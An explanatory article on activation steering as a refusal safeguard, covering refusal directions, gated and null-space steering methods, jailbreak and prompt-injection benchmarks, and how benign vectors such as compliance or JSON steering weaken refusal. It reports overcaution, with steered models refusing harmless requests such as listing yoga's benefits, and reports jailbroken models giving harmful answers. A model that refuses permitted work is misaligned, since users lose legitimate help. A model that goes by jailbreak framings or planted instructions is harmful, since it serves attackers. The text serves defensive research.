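# Activation steering as a safety layer: when it strengthens and when it weakens RLHF and system prompts

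## How training, system prompts and steering each affect refusal

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models as assistants want them to answer ordinary questions and refuse harmful requests. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal state while it runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers at some point in the computation. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, first used such changes in experiments. Developers have since used them to control models in practice, and some propose steering as an extra layer of safety.

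Steering adds to two older controls on refusal. Training teaches a model to refuse, and a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message) can tell it what to refuse. A developer who uses all three has a safeguard stack, meaning several safety mechanisms deployed together around or inside one model. Adding a control does not necessarily make the model harder to misuse, because all three act on the same decision inside the model and one can undo the effect of another.

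### Activations and the residual stream

Today's language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, called the token's activation. In a mid-sized model, this list has several thousand entries.

A model layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes something and adds the result:

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + feed-forward output

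Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward part works on the token's own numbers. Both add their results to a running sum called the residual stream, which passes information between layers. The standard account of it comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In experiments on two small language models, *Talking Heads* traced how earlier layers write features into a narrow part of the residual stream and later layers read them out. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

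Steering is possible because each layer adds its output to the model's activations. If a developer adds a vector at a middle layer, later layers process it just as they process the output of any earlier layer. The result is predictable only if concepts also correspond, at least roughly, to directions in activation space, so that moving an activation one way makes the text more formal, for example, and moving it the opposite way makes it less formal. This idea, called the linear representation hypothesis, probably does not hold for every concept or layer, but steering needs only an approximate version of it.

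### Three places to intervene

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses a landscape metaphor to distinguish the three controls by what they change. Training reshapes the landscape, a prompt changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path.

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it gets, harmful or not. Post-training, the stage after pretraining, turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of better and worse responses, without a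 second model. All of these methods change the model's weights, which are its permanent parameters, so their effects reach every conversation and are hard to reverse.

A system prompt changes a model's input but not its weights. The prompt passes through the same layers as the rest of the input, so, like steering, it shifts the model's activations. It is easy to write or remove, though its effect can depend heavily on wording. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved how its Claude Opus 5 model handled harmful requests, compared with the same model without a system prompt.

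Steering changes the activations directly. If h is an activation, v the steering vector and α the steering strength, the steered activation is

h′ = h + αv

Steering changes neither the weights nor the user's message, and setting α to zero restores the original model. In deployed systems, a steering layer is an intervention of this kind that the developer keeps switched on. Ostermann and colleagues describe steering as precise, requiring few resources and easy to reverse, but they list its interaction with RLHF and other alignment training as an open problem and warn that steering could circumvent that training.

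### How developers make a steering vector

The commonest recipe is a difference in means. The developer collects one set of inputs that show the wanted property and another set that lack it, runs the model on both, records the activations at a chosen model layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it)

Whatever the two sets share tends to cancel, leaving the direction in which they differ, so the sets need to be carefully matched. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) obtained a vector for JSON, a structured data format, by running each query with and without a request for JSON at the end and averaging the differences. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions about traits such as openness, with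 paired prompts that were identical up to the final answer letter.

Once the vector exists, the developer must still choose the model layer, the token positions and the strength α. Some studies add the vector at every token, others only at the last token before the reply. The strength can also vary with the current activation. For the JSON vector, Xiong and colleagues add just enough to bring the activation's component along the vector up to its average on prompts that ask for JSON.

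Some developers instead find directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. They then steer with one or more of those features, adding them to the activations in the same way.

### The refusal direction

The same subtraction yields a direction for refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared a model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, measured just after the end of the user's instruction. They repeated this at every layer and kept the vector that worked best on separate validation examples. They did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

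Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, a steered Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction from the models' activations largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests. These results led to the working definition of a refusal direction as the direction in activation space that best separates requests the model refuses from those it answers.

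*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tested how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably in two small open models. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough, and several different directions each worked about equally well on their own. But even five directions together did not reliably control refusal in general contexts, such as turning down a harmless question because an instruction says to refuse everything. Refusals produced by a written instruction may therefore depend on different mechanisms from those produced by training, so a single vector may not reinforce both.

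*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also found distinct directions across 11 categories of refusal. But steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off, in which the model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

Recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separable. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are close together around the twelfth layer and diverge in later ones. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaks as harmful requests wrapped in a framing, such as roleplay, that is meant to get past refusal training. Chua and colleagues measured successful jailbreaks of three kinds and found that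 one lowered the refusal signal, one lowered the harmfulness signal, and one lowered both. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reviews earlier studies with similar findings. A disguised request therefore tends to start with a weaker safety signal than a plain one.

### Why the first few tokens matter

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety-trained models differ from the pretrained models they came from mainly in the first few tokens of a reply. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

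These stock openings account for much of the models' refusal behavior. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, as judged by GPT-4. Forcing its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that figure to 2.1%. A model that has begun to refuse usually goes on refusing, because that is how such sentences continue in ordinary text. Conversely, forcing the safety-trained models' replies to begin with harmful text raised their rate of harmful answers from near zero to over 50%.

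Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training mainly affects the opening of a response. People who write example responses almost never begin a harmful answer and then break off, and in RLHF a model that reliably opens with a refusal is hardly ever penalised for what would have come later. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical argument in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. If the pretrained model already gives the next token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its token probabilities, from which training computes its updates, is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). When ε is small, the model therefore has little left to learn at that position. The theorem describes an idealised case, since in the models they measured these probabilities rose sharply after the opening but only to around 0.5.

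The pattern still appears in newer systems, sometimes in a different form. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, the refusal signal persists while the model reads a harmful request, then drops at the first token it generates. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. But the shallowness comes from particular training methods. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100 of the reply.

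For steering, the consequence is easiest to see if one splits a reply in two, as Xiong and colleagues do. With x the request, y the reply and k the length of its opening,

P(y given x) = P(first k tokens given x) × P(the rest given x and those k tokens)

A steering vector applied from the start of generation changes the first factor, and the second then follows from the opening the model produces. A modest amount of steering at the right moment can therefore determine the whole reply.

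### The refusal margin

How big a push does it take? A simple model helps here. Suppose the model refuses when a score passes a threshold. Let w be the refusal direction, h the activation of a request and b the threshold. The score is the dot product w·h, which measures how far h extends along w, and the refusal margin is

m = w·h − b

A positive margin means refusal and a negative one means an answer. Steering replaces h with h + αv, so the margin becomes

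m′ = w·(h + αv) − b = m + α(w·v)

The added term, α(w·v), does not depend on the request, so a fixed vector at fixed strength moves harmful and harmless requests by the same amount. That amount depends only on the strength and on how far v points along w, not on what the developer made v to do. For example, a vector for JSON output will weaken refusal if it points partly against w, and will have no effect on refusal if it is perpendicular to w.

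An example with invented numbers shows which requests the shift affects. A direct harmful request has a margin of +3, a disguised version has +0.5, and a harmless question with alarming wording has −0.5.

| Request (all numbers invented) | No steering | Shift of −1 | Shift of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | +3, refused | +2, refused | +4, refused |
| Disguised harmful request | +0.5, refused | −0.5, answered | +1.5, refused |
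| Harmless, alarming wording | −0.5, answered | −1.5, answered | +0.5, refused |

With a shift of −1, the model still refuses the direct request but answers the disguised one. With a shift of +1, it refuses the disguised request by a wider margin but also refuses a legitimate one. Both shifts change the outcome only for requests near the threshold. Gated steering tries to avoid this tradeoff by applying the vector only when the input or the current activation meets some condition.

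Researchers have to estimate w and b, because neither is an explicit parameter of the model. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier at each model layer to tell requests the model refuses from those it answers, using the activation at the last input token, and took the classifier's weights as w. It then steered activations one standard deviation in each direction along a group of sparse-autoencoder features close to w. Llama-3.1-8B normally left 18.2% of harmless requests without a substantive answer. Steering towards refusal raised that to 32.8%, and steering towards compliance lowered it to 3.7%. Stronger steering towards compliance also made the model answer more of the harmful requests. Steering along w alone had less effect, and on Qwen3-8B it hardly changed the share of harmless requests refused.

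The wording of a request also moves the margin. Miao and colleagues prefixed harmless requests with a statement of distress, which shifted activations towards refusal by 0.16 standard deviations in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen. Llama's refusal rate on those requests rose from 18.2% to 21.4%, while Qwen's rose from 5.7% to 22.9%. Since similar shifts along w had such different effects, a single projection is at best a partial proxy for the decision to refuse. Evidence is mixed on how well the margin predicts the effect of steering on real attacks.

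*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the word "margin", but to compare the likelihoods a model assigns to a refusal and to a helpful response to the same request. The refusal margin above instead describes the model's activations.

### When steering counts as a constraint

Two measures of model behaviour mostly show whether a steering layer helps. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. For example, Li and colleagues compute both on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful and harmless requests, using GPT-4o-mini to label each response safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible.

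Neither rate can be interpreted without knowing the test set and the judge. Xiong and colleagues used the 400 harmful requests of HarmBench and a classifier trained for that benchmark. Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Because a reply can contain none of these phrases and still be gibberish, they also used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to detect harmful content. An attack success rate of 20% in one study may therefore not be comparable with 20% in another. Changes measured within one study, with the same requests and judge, are more reliable.

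Both rates are necessary because a model can easily score well on either one alone. A model that refuses everything, for example, has an attack success rate of zero. The trade-off also appears in deployed products. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more requests that it should have answered.

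A steering layer is a constraint if it lowers the attack success rate for both direct and disguised requests at a tolerable false refusal rate. It works as a jailbreak if it raises the attack success rate, whatever its purpose. The definition covers refusal steering, which aims to make a model refuse harmful requests more often, and benign steering, which targets something else, such as format, style or helpfulness. The tolerable false refusal rate depends on the product and is lower for a medical helpline than for a toy.

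The same steering vectors can strengthen or weaken refusal, depending on their sign. Yang and colleagues steered a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with refusal vectors on JailbreakBench. The attack success rate was 45% without steering, 21% with the vectors pointing towards refusal and 75% with the sign reversed.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can steer it as they like, and steering it against refusal is expected to make it less safe. In the threat model of Xiong and colleagues, the developer instead fixes the vector and its strength, and the attacker can only send messages and read replies. Any loss of safety from steering then comes from the developer's own choice of vector, and the attacker can exploit it with ordinary prompts.

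## Steering designed to make a model refuse more harmful requests

The best evidence that steering can constrain a model comes from the crudest kind of refusal steering, in which the developer adds a refusal vector to the activations of every request at a fixed strength. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with a subtler one of its own. The test applied seven kinds of jailbreak to 100 harmful questions from AdvBench, a standard benchmark, and GPT-4o judged the replies. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B blocked 48% of the attacks, Qwen2.5-7B 21% and Gemma-2-9B 25%. With the refusal vector added, Llama and Qwen blocked every attack and Gemma blocked 99%.

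The steered models also refused harmless requests, as the refusal-margin model predicts for a push applied regardless of the request. Sheng and colleagues measured this on XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Llama's false refusal rate rose from 8% to 96% and Gemma's from 18% to 94%. Qwen refused only 28% of these questions, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 96% to 1%.

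Steering at lower strength causes fewer false refusals. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes adding a refusal direction, learned by training a model against jailbreaks, to the original Qwen3-8B. The model refused more jailbreaks as the strength rose. False refusals stayed near zero up to a strength of 5 and reached about 21% at the strongest setting.

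Milder steering also blocks fewer attacks. According to *FineSteer* (2026), fixed vectors work poorly against attacks written in cipher or as code, because developers extract the vectors from refusals of ordinary text. Yet Sheng and colleagues' plain refusal vector stopped every attack of both kinds. The most likely explanation for the difference is that they steered more strongly. The fixed-vector methods in the *FineSteer* comparison are designed to preserve harmless answers, and one of them, Jailbreak Antidote, blocked none of the cipher attacks on Llama when Sheng and colleagues tested it.

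### What one amplified feature cost

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) had already found the loss of ability on unrelated tasks in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model with extensive safety training. To find features for refusal, they had the model refuse one typical harmful request and listed the features active during its reply, of which there were fewer than 100. They tested candidates on 250 prompts and picked the one that raised refusals most consistently.

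Their method clamps the feature, holding it at a set value whatever the input. They used a value of 10 for balance and 12 for maximum safety, and compared both with a system prompt advising the model to consider safety before responding. The single-turn prompts came from WildGuard, a set that includes jailbreak-style requests. The multi-turn tests used Crescendo, an attack that works over several turns of conversation, on five harmful topics.

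| Phi-3 Mini | No steering | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| False refusals (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Attack success rate (Crescendo) | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

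Steering raised refusals of single requests far more than the system prompt did. Against Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, the system prompt did slightly better than the stronger clamp and barely lowered performance on knowledge and maths. The milder clamp raised the attack success rate on one of the five topics, from 23.7% to 27.5%.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the steered model scored lower on benchmarks because it got more questions wrong, not because it refused to answer them. On multiple-choice questions, it also chose option C more often. Clamping an unrelated feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy could lower the scores even more. The drop therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to an unusual value on every input, rather than from refusal itself. In a smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, steering also raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts, from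 60% to 80%, while lowering MMLU from 68% to 59%. O'Brien and colleagues suggested steering only when a prompt calls for it.

### Switching the vector on when a condition is met

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, had worked out such a method, known as CAST. It uses three ingredients. A behaviour vector v pushes towards refusal, a condition vector c represents a kind of request, such as a harmful one, and a threshold θ decides whether the current request is close enough to that kind. The steered activation is

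h′ = h + f·αv

where f is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To check the condition, CAST compares h with its projection onto c, using the cosine of the angle between them. This simplifies to

similarity = |h·c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

so the gate depends only on how closely h lines up with c and not on how long h is. (In practice Lee and colleagues also squash the projection with a tanh function, which they found more predictable.) Once the condition holds, the model adds v at every later step of the reply.

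Lee and colleagues derived the behaviour vector from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer. For the condition vector, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts across 45 categories and matched each with a harmless one. They then used a grid search to choose the model layer, the similarity threshold and whether the similarity must be above or below it. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the check happens at layer 7, and the behaviour vector is applied when the similarity is below 0.048, because harmful prompts are less similar to the condition vector than harmless ones at that layer.

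The test used 450 new harmful requests from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. With steering, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of the harmful requests, up from 19.3%, while its false refusals rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Qwen 1.5 Chat refused 90.7%, up from 45.8%, and its false refusals rose from zero to 2.2%. An unsteered Llama 3.1 8B, which had been through more safety training, refused 76.2% of the harmful requests and 2.0% of the harmless ones. On plain requests, gated steering therefore gave the two models with less safety training roughly the same refusal behaviour as Llama, without changing their weights.

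Jailbreaks are harder to block, since a disguised request may not activate the gate. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, CAST blocked 81% of attacks on Llama, 67% on Qwen and 73% on Gemma. With CAST, all three models also scored zero on both sets of maths problems. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the gate misclassifying maths problems as harmful. The gate may have been poorly calibrated. A later test of CAST, described below, found almost no loss of general knowledge on the same Llama model.

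Gated steering can work well when the gate is fitted to the attack it faces. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests gated refusal steering against prefix injection, an attack that gets the reply to open with compliant words because the first few tokens strongly influence the rest. Steering cut the attack success rate from 98.2% to 3.3% over 600 prompts. The rate with steering was 1.5% and 2.0% when judged by models from two other families, and a gate fitted on AdvBench also worked on HarmBench. These results are among the clearest for steering as a defense, but they cover only one type of attack.

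### A push that shrinks to nothing on harmless requests

A gate makes a yes-or-no decision. AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues' main method, has no gate. It replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that computes a separate push for each activation:

h′ = h + αΔh

Δh should be about zero when h comes from a harmless request and about equal to the refusal vector r when h comes from a harmful one.

For harmless activations, the requirement is ΔH = 0, where H is a matrix whose columns are a large sample of those activations. This holds exactly when every row of Δ is perpendicular to every column of H. The vectors perpendicular to all the columns form the null space of H.

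H may have a great many columns, so Sheng and colleagues work with HHᵀ instead, whose size depends only on the length of an activation. It has the same null space. If HHᵀx = 0, then xᵀHHᵀx = 0 as well, and that number is the squared length of Hᵀx, so x must be perpendicular to every column of H. The eigenvectors of HHᵀ with eigenvalue zero therefore span the null space. With those eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix U,

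P = UUᵀ

is a projection that removes from an activation everything lying in directions that harmless activations use. It follows that PH = 0. Any matrix of the form Δ = MP then satisfies ΔH = MPH = 0, whatever M is.

That leaves M free for the harmful case. Let the columns of H₁ be harmful activations, and let R be a matrix of the same width with r in every column. Sheng and colleagues choose M to minimise

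‖MPH₁ − R‖² + γ‖MP‖²

The first term fits the map so that it turns each harmful activation into r. The second, weighted by γ, keeps the map's entries small to prevent overfitting. The problem has an exact solution, so the map can be computed without gradient descent.

An example with invented two-number activations shows the steps. Suppose the harmless activations are (1, 1) and (2, 2), a typical harmful one is (3, 1), and the refusal vector is r = (0, 2). The harmless activations lie on the diagonal, so the null space is the line perpendicular to it, through (1, −1), and

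P(a, b) = ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2)

This sends both harmless activations to zero and the harmful one to (1, −1). M must now turn (1, −1) into (0, 2). With γ set to zero, the smallest such map gives

Δ(a, b) = (0, a − b)

The harmless activations get a push of zero, and the harmful one gets (0, 2), which is r in full.

Two further activations fall between these cases. A disguised harmful request at (2.5, 2) gets a push of (0, 0.5), a quarter of r, while an unusual but harmless request at (2, 1) gets (0, 1), half of r. Because the push grows with distance from the harmless sample, a jailbreak that makes a harmful request resemble an ordinary one weakens the push, and a harmless request unlike anything in the sample is still pushed towards refusal. The mathematics limits the push on requests that resemble the sample but guarantees nothing about harmful ones.

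In real models, harmless activations vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen share of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. As a result, steering moves harmless activations a little. Their method still did much better than the alternatives on the three models they tested. In this table, GSM8K scores are accuracies, and a blocked attack is one that GPT-4o judged to have failed.

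| Model | Method | Attacks blocked | False refusals (XSTest) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No steering | 48.0% | 7.6% | 81% |
| | Always-on refusal vector | 100% | 96.0% | 65% |
| | CAST | 80.6% | 10.0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 8.8% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No steering | 20.6% | 2.8% | 96% |
| | Always-on refusal vector | 100% | 28.4% | 1% |
| | CAST | 67.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 4.4% | 95% |
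| Gemma-2-9B | No steering | 24.7% | 18.0% | 79% |
| | Always-on refusal vector | 99.4% | 94.0% | 0% |
| | CAST | 73.0% | 23.6% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 20.8% | 79% |

AlphaSteer did worst against cipher attacks on Llama, blocking 63% of them. Sheng and colleagues say they do not know how well it works on larger models or on reasoning models.

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same constraint to models that accept images, to defend against images altered to provoke harmful answers. Under the strongest alteration, attacks on MiniGPT-4 succeeded 7.3% of the time with this method, compared with 9.1% with ASTRA, an earlier steering defence, and 37.3% with ECSO, a defence that turns suspicious images into text.

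### How the methods did in other hands

All these figures come from researchers testing their own methods. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) independently tests always-on steering, CAST, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer (which varies the steering strength with a signal of harmfulness). For each model, the test began with 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. Each prompt came with 19 variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 harmless prompts that shared either its structure or its alarming words. WildGuard classified whether each reply was a refusal, and agreed with human raters 92.6% of the time.

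In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmful prompts refused and the second the share of harmless neighbours refused.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1% / 1.4% | 32.2% / 0.8% | 31.2% / 2.9% | 18.2% / 1.2% |
| Always-on | 95.6% / 33.2% | 89.9% / 36.8% | 88.4% / 52.2% | 87.1% / 71.6% |
| CAST | 82.5% / 17.6% | 67.5% / 8.6% | 81.5% / 29.2% | 58.5% / 23.2% |
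| AdaSteer | 87.9% / 15.6% | 77.2% / 4.0% | 88.5% / 34.7% | 87.6% / 13.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5% / 5.8% | 73.2% / 4.2% | 87.7% / 26.2% | 65.8% / 5.2% |

Every method made every model refuse harmful prompts far more often, including prompts the model had previously answered. This is strong evidence that refusal steering works as a constraint, at least against attacks of this kind. The selective methods also kept most of the benefit of always-on steering, with far fewer false refusals.

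But these methods also refused harmless prompts more often than their inventors had reported. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer refused 26% of the harmless neighbours, compared with 9% of the XSTest questions in Sheng and colleagues' own experiments. Most of the wrongly refused prompts had the form of the harmful request but none of its content. This would be expected if AlphaSteer's harmless sample contained few prompts of that form, because its map spares only activations that resemble the sample.

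Steering also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. AlphaSteer reduced them by between 2.5 and 10.3 percentage points, whereas Sheng and colleagues had found almost no loss on maths. CAST reduced them by at most 3.4 points. On Llama the drop was only 0.07 points, but CAST made the model refuse 29% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed those refusals.

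The ranking of methods can also change when other researchers reimplement them. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes a gate that scales the steering separately for each token, found that AlphaSteer gave a worse trade-off on all three models tested, most clearly on Qwen 2.5 7B. Sheng and colleagues reported that AlphaSteer blocked 97% of attacks on a model of the same family and size, with almost no downside. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so the ranking is much less certain than the finding that these methods raise refusals.

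### Setting a floor instead of adding a push

Many jailbreaks ask a model to play a character who would comply. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with researchers at Anthropic, derives a direction from personas rather than from refusal. Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the model's ordinary assistant persona. The further an activation lies along the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, the more the model is behaving as its usual self.

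Their intervention, activation capping, sets a floor on that position. With v the axis, scaled to length one, and τ the floor,

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 2. An activation at 5 along the axis is above the floor, so the minimum is zero and nothing changes. An activation at 0.5 is 1.5 below the floor, so the formula adds 1.5v to bring it up to 2. Capping is a form of gated steering in which the size of the correction depends on how far the activation is below the floor. Other researchers have used similar thresholds to steer models towards honesty.

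Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of positions recorded while the models played roles or answered as themselves. That percentile is close to the ordinary assistant's average position. Capping a single layer had too little effect, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The test used 1,100 persona jailbreaks, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the responses. Without steering, these attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the study's three models. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. If the starting rates for the two capped models were in that range, roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks still worked.

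That is a much weaker defence than AlphaSteer's figures suggest, but the two are hard to compare because Lu and colleagues used larger models and a single family of attacks. They also chose the layers and the floor using results from these same tests, so the 60% is probably somewhat optimistic. They did not report a false refusal rate for capping.

Unlike refusal vectors, capping can prevent harmful answers without making the model refuse. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models mostly engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. Asked in character for ways to disrupt a business, a steered Llama suggested organising a boycott. Capping also helped in conversations with no attacker. While talking to a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted away from its assistant persona and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated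 this.

### Attacks that respond to the steering

Most of the evidence above does not show whether these results would hold against an attacker who can react to the defence. Researchers prepare a fixed attack in advance and run it against each defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack after seeing how the steered model responds, or designs it with knowledge of the steering. Real attackers can at least revise their attacks, since they see the model's replies.

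The persona jailbreaks of Lu and colleagues came from an existing dataset. Canesse and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts, but did not adapt it to the steered models' responses. Sheng and colleagues generated their seven attacks from the 100 AdvBench questions, and their main account of the experiments does not describe re-optimising them against each steered model. The newer *TERM* (2026), a method that adjusts the residual stream, was also tested on fixed prompts. It achieved the best average defence against seven attacks, with false refusal rates of 1.4% on Llama-3.1, 0.6% on Qwen2.5 and 6.8% on Gemma-2. For a fair comparison, the defended and undefended models received identical prompts. That is the right way to measure improvement on known attacks, but it does not allow attacks to change in response to the defence.

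The fullest adaptive test of steering concerns indirect prompt injection, a different problem in which an AI agent reads an email or web page that contains instructions and obeys them as if they came from its user. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) of Microsoft found a direction associated with treating text as an instruction and subtracted it from every token of retrieved content. Leaving the user's own message unsteered helps preserve performance on ordinary tasks, which stayed at 93% to 100% of its normal level across five open models.

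Russinovich tried attackers of increasing strength on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI:

- **Replayed attacks.** Of 2,052 attempts using texts that had succeeded in a public contest, 128 worked on the undefended model and none on the steered one.
- **Attacks rewritten against the live agent.** The success rate fell from 67% to 17.5%. On a second model, Qwen3-30B, it fell from 73% to 18.8%.
- **Attacks optimised with the exact vector in hand.** These succeeded in 2 of 52 cases.
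- **A search over many wordings.** When the goal was to make the agent call a tool of the attacker's choosing, at least one wording worked in 3 of 18 cases. When the goal was to alter the details of a legitimate call, one worked in 13 of 18.

This is encouraging for steering in general, because even an attacker who knew the vector usually failed, so the defence did not depend on keeping it secret. But the same defence blocked every replayed attack and let through almost a fifth of the rewritten ones, so testing only with replayed attacks would have made it look far stronger than it was. AlphaSteer's 92% to 98% may also fall against rewritten attacks, but the size of the drop can't be known without running that test.

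Gated steering may be more vulnerable to attack than CounterSteer, which is always on and so has no detector to fool. CAST steers only when a request crosses a threshold, so a harmful request that doesn't cross it is handled by the unsteered model. AlphaSteer has no threshold, but its steering gets weaker the more a request resembles harmless ones.

The evidence is less favourable against attackers who can see inside the model. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports breaking AdaSteer with an attack that itself steers activations, though such an attack matters only for open-weight models. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) sets a demanding standard for evaluating JBShield, a related defence that works on internal representations, by assuming that the attacker knows the weights, the directions and the detection thresholds. Few evaluations of refusal steering make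 this assumption.

### Use in deployed products

A search found no documented use of refusal steering in a deployed product. Speed is unlikely to be the reason. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (2025) reports average reply times on Llama 3.1 8B of 1.60 seconds without any defence, 1.70 with a system prompt, 1.76 with CAST and 1.81 with AlphaSteer.

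Companies do use activations for safety, but to monitor models rather than steer them. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed activation probes, which are small classifiers that detect misuse from a model's activations. A probe that takes little compute screens the traffic first, and checks that take more compute follow where needed.

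If such probes can reliably detect harmful requests, a developer can block the replies outright instead of using gated steering, with no risk of degrading the model's answers. Steering is more useful where detection is unreliable. O'Brien and colleagues suggested using it for borderline prompts, where a classifier's result is uncertain and blocking would turn away too many legitimate users.

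## How steering for unrelated goals weakens refusal

Most uses of steering have nothing to do with refusal. A developer may add a vector to every conversation to get valid JSON, fewer factual errors or a consistent brand voice. The refusal-margin model predicts that some of these vectors will weaken refusal, and several research groups have measured the effect. It ranges from a barely visible drop in refusals to compliance with most harmful requests.

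### Vectors for compliance and for JSON

Xiong and colleagues steered three open chat models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, as a developer might to make a product more useful. They built the vectors entirely from harmless data. They derived the compliance vector, meant to stop the models from refusing reasonable requests, from 100 everyday Alpaca instructions. They derived the JSON vector, meant for applications that need structured output, from 400 queries.

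Both vectors had their intended effects. On 100 new harmless instructions, the compliance vector cut Gemma's refusals from 18% to 1%, Llama-2's from 9% to 6% and Llama-3's from 2% to 0%. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON on all three models, for example from 61% to 74% on Llama-2.

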